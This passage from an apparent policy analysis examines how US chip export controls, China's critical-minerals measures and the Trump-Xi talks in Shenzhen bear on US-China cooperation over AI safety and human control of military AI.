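The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described its best-known result to CNBC, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". That rule might cover only the order to begin a campaign, while a rule about any military decision would also cover a drone choosing one target. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement wasn't in any written statement released after the talks.

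| Commitment | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Written statement | Written statement |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Written statement | Written statement |
| AI under human control in general (November 2026) | No written account in the first days | Xi's words in the written account |
| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI (November 2026) | Bessent on television | Not in the written account |

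CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that, by China's account, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a human would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

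Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but the evidence that both leaders agreed to it is much weaker. It could also change very little, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 100 targets is technically involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries. He said that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

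### Why Shenzhen settles little

Supporters of controls can fairly say that a significant new restriction didn't stop Xi from meeting Trump, praising him or discussing AI. Bessent insisted that competition had nothing to do with the military understanding. Both countries would suffer if an AI system started a war by mistake, so each has a reason to cooperate on preventing that, whatever it thinks of chip policy.

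But Xi had other reasons to meet. He was hosting the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, wanted lower tariffs, and had a Communist Party congress coming up in 2027, so he had a lot to lose by cancelling. The commitments on AI were so general that neither leader had to give anything up to make them, and Xi therefore had little to gain by withholding them as punishment for the chip rule.

Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected to the rule on 17 November, accusing Washington of deviating from what the two leaders had agreed and promising countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way". The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

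Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said China was being patient but might still respond, depending on how much the measures hurt Chinese companies. The harm may not be clear for months, because data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February to get licences. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Strict enforcement could therefore hurt China much more than the measures had by the time Xi met Trump.

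The timing of American restrictions also depends on diplomacy. Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before the trip, and when reporters asked about divisions in his administration over China, he replied, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." If Washington holds back the measures most likely to ruin a meeting, then meetings that go ahead despite other measures are weaker evidence that controls don't obstruct talks.

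No one can observe what the two countries would have agreed without the controls. They might have started exchanging test results or produced the same vague statements. Guo Shan, of Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of safety talks had probably narrowed. She blamed the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China and the divisions it exposed in Washington, which left Beijing unsure whom to talk to. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) expected the scandal to bring tighter controls but not to end the dialogue. He opposes the controls, so he had no obvious motive to play down the harm they do.

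American policy on regulation may be a bigger obstacle to cooperation on AI safety than chip controls are. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. If American negotiators followed his first statement, they would have trouble agreeing to binding rules even with no limits on what Nvidia could sell to China.

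### Minerals and the January deadlines

Chinese retaliation against the controls has already done damage. In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths. These metals are used in strong magnets for motors and weapons. Both sides then shelved these measures. The Straits Times credits Beijing's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in that year's trade war.

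Reports give different dates for the end of China's suspension of its critical-minerals ban because Beijing changed the date and because a separate truce ends at about the same time. The correct dates are:

- 10 January 2027 for the trade truce, including tariff relief and the pause in the additional rare-earth controls.
- 27 January 2027 for the suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

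NDTV reported that China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports could return in late November, which was correct at the time. On 24 November, the commerce ministry extended the suspension of the ban from 28 November to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension also covers very hard industrial materials and stricter checks on graphite exports. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* distinguishes between the two January dates.

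The suspension leaves in place the 2024 order's ban on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

China's leverage varies a lot by material. The US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. Other countries could replace the antimony more easily than the gallium. They could extract gallium while refining aluminium, but building the plants would take years. AI accelerators are made mainly of silicon, so a gallium ban would probably hurt makers of radar and radio equipment more than Nvidia.

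Minerals affect AI safety because of how the two governments have organised their talks. UDN reports that they are preparing the AI dialogue within their trade consultations, under He and Bessent, which gives the dialogue powerful sponsors who meet often. But if a dispute over chips ended the truce and the trade negotiators stopped meeting, the AI dialogue could stop too, even if neither side had a complaint about it. A separate channel between technical officials, closer to the Geneva arrangement, would be better protected from trade disputes but might get less attention from the leaders.

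So far Beijing has kept the truce going. Officials held farm-trade talks on 23 and 24 November, after the chip rule took effect, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. The mood had worsened by 1 December, when the commerce ministry said Washington was trying to suppress Chinese AI by restricting remote computing (蕭, *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*). The United States says China hasn't kept its promise to make it easier for American companies to get rare earths, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

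Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but Congress could disrupt their plans. Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触* describes lawmakers trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill that month. Chim Lee, of the Economist Intelligence Unit, told CNA that the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment were likely to be "a pretty big red line for China".

### Contact between scientists

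Chip controls don't legally prevent scientists from publishing safety research together, because US export law generally doesn't cover published research. In May 2024, 19 months after the first chip controls, the journal *Science* published a paper by 25 authors on extreme AI risks. They included the Canadian computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

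Many of the same people attend the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western scientists try to agree on the main dangers. They first met in England in October 2023, the month BIS widened its controls, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing they proposed red lines for AI systems. For example, no system should help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval.

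These meetings show that scientists can reach agreement despite the controls. But the participants chose to come because they already worried about AI, and they can't make companies or governments follow their recommendations. Sheehan thinks unofficial dialogues suit less sensitive subjects, and he also wants Americans to learn from China's experience of requiring companies to register and test their models.

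Chinese companies have also made safety promises while the controls were in force. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, the same month as the memory restrictions, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba signed separate commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. All these commitments are voluntary, so signing them is weak evidence of what the companies do.

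In January 2025 BIS put Zhipu on its Entity List, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. The accusation may be right, but the listing also made it riskier for American companies to deal with the first Chinese developer to sign an international safety pledge. Lawyers tend to be cautious about dealings with listed companies, and their caution can block exchanges that the law allows. In 2019, after the United States listed Huawei, the engineering association IEEE stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals because it feared breaking the law. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules, which hadn't required it.

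Visa and travel limits obstruct cooperation more directly than chip controls do. Since 2020 the United States has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Rubio announced that the United States would aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields, though Trump soon said Chinese students were welcome. On the Chinese side, The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

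A government could ban chip sales and still let scientists travel, so these limits are evidence about decoupling as a whole more than about export controls. Stanford University's AI Index found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors grew only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest growth in a decade. The first broad chip controls came a year later, so the pandemic and American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties are more likely explanations for the slowdown.

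The two governments also renewed their general science agreement in December 2024, 11 days after the memory restrictions. However, they limited it to basic research and excluded work on critical and emerging technologies. Safety research on frontier models does not fit clearly into either category.

### Trading controls for an agreement

Some people, including Sebastian Mallaby, argue that export controls help cooperation on AI safety by giving Washington something to trade. The argument has some precedent, but the known deals so far were not about AI safety.

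In mid-2025 Washington lifted a short-lived restriction on chip-design software as part of a deal that restored supplies of rare earths. Howard Lutnick said Washington had also included the H20 in a trade deal over magnets. Later that year Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries while China suspended its new rare-earth controls. So Beijing will give up something for looser controls. But Washington has used the controls to get minerals, and once it has made a concession in return for magnets, it cannot offer the same one for safety commitments.

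There is no good evidence that either government has offered looser chip controls in return for AI safety measures. Chips didn't come up in Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen or in the Chinese account of the meeting. When Trump talked that week about eventually selling Blackwell chips to China, he didn't ask for any safety commitment in return. But a private offer could easily have gone unreported, especially if the other side rejected it.

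An offer of H200s would probably achieve little, because Beijing has been keeping most of them out. MacCarthy thinks Chinese leaders would rather accept worse chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. They might value access to rented chips abroad, or a promise not to tighten the limits on chipmaking machines, more than H200s. Supporters of controls would be especially reluctant to trade the machines, since China couldn't return what it had learned from using them.

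The bills in Congress would also affect what Trump could offer. A ban written into law would make an American threat more credible, but he couldn't lift it on his own in return for a Chinese promise. Congress could make a ban more useful for bargaining by letting the president waive it once China had carried out a specific safety measure, such as letting outside experts test a model before its release.
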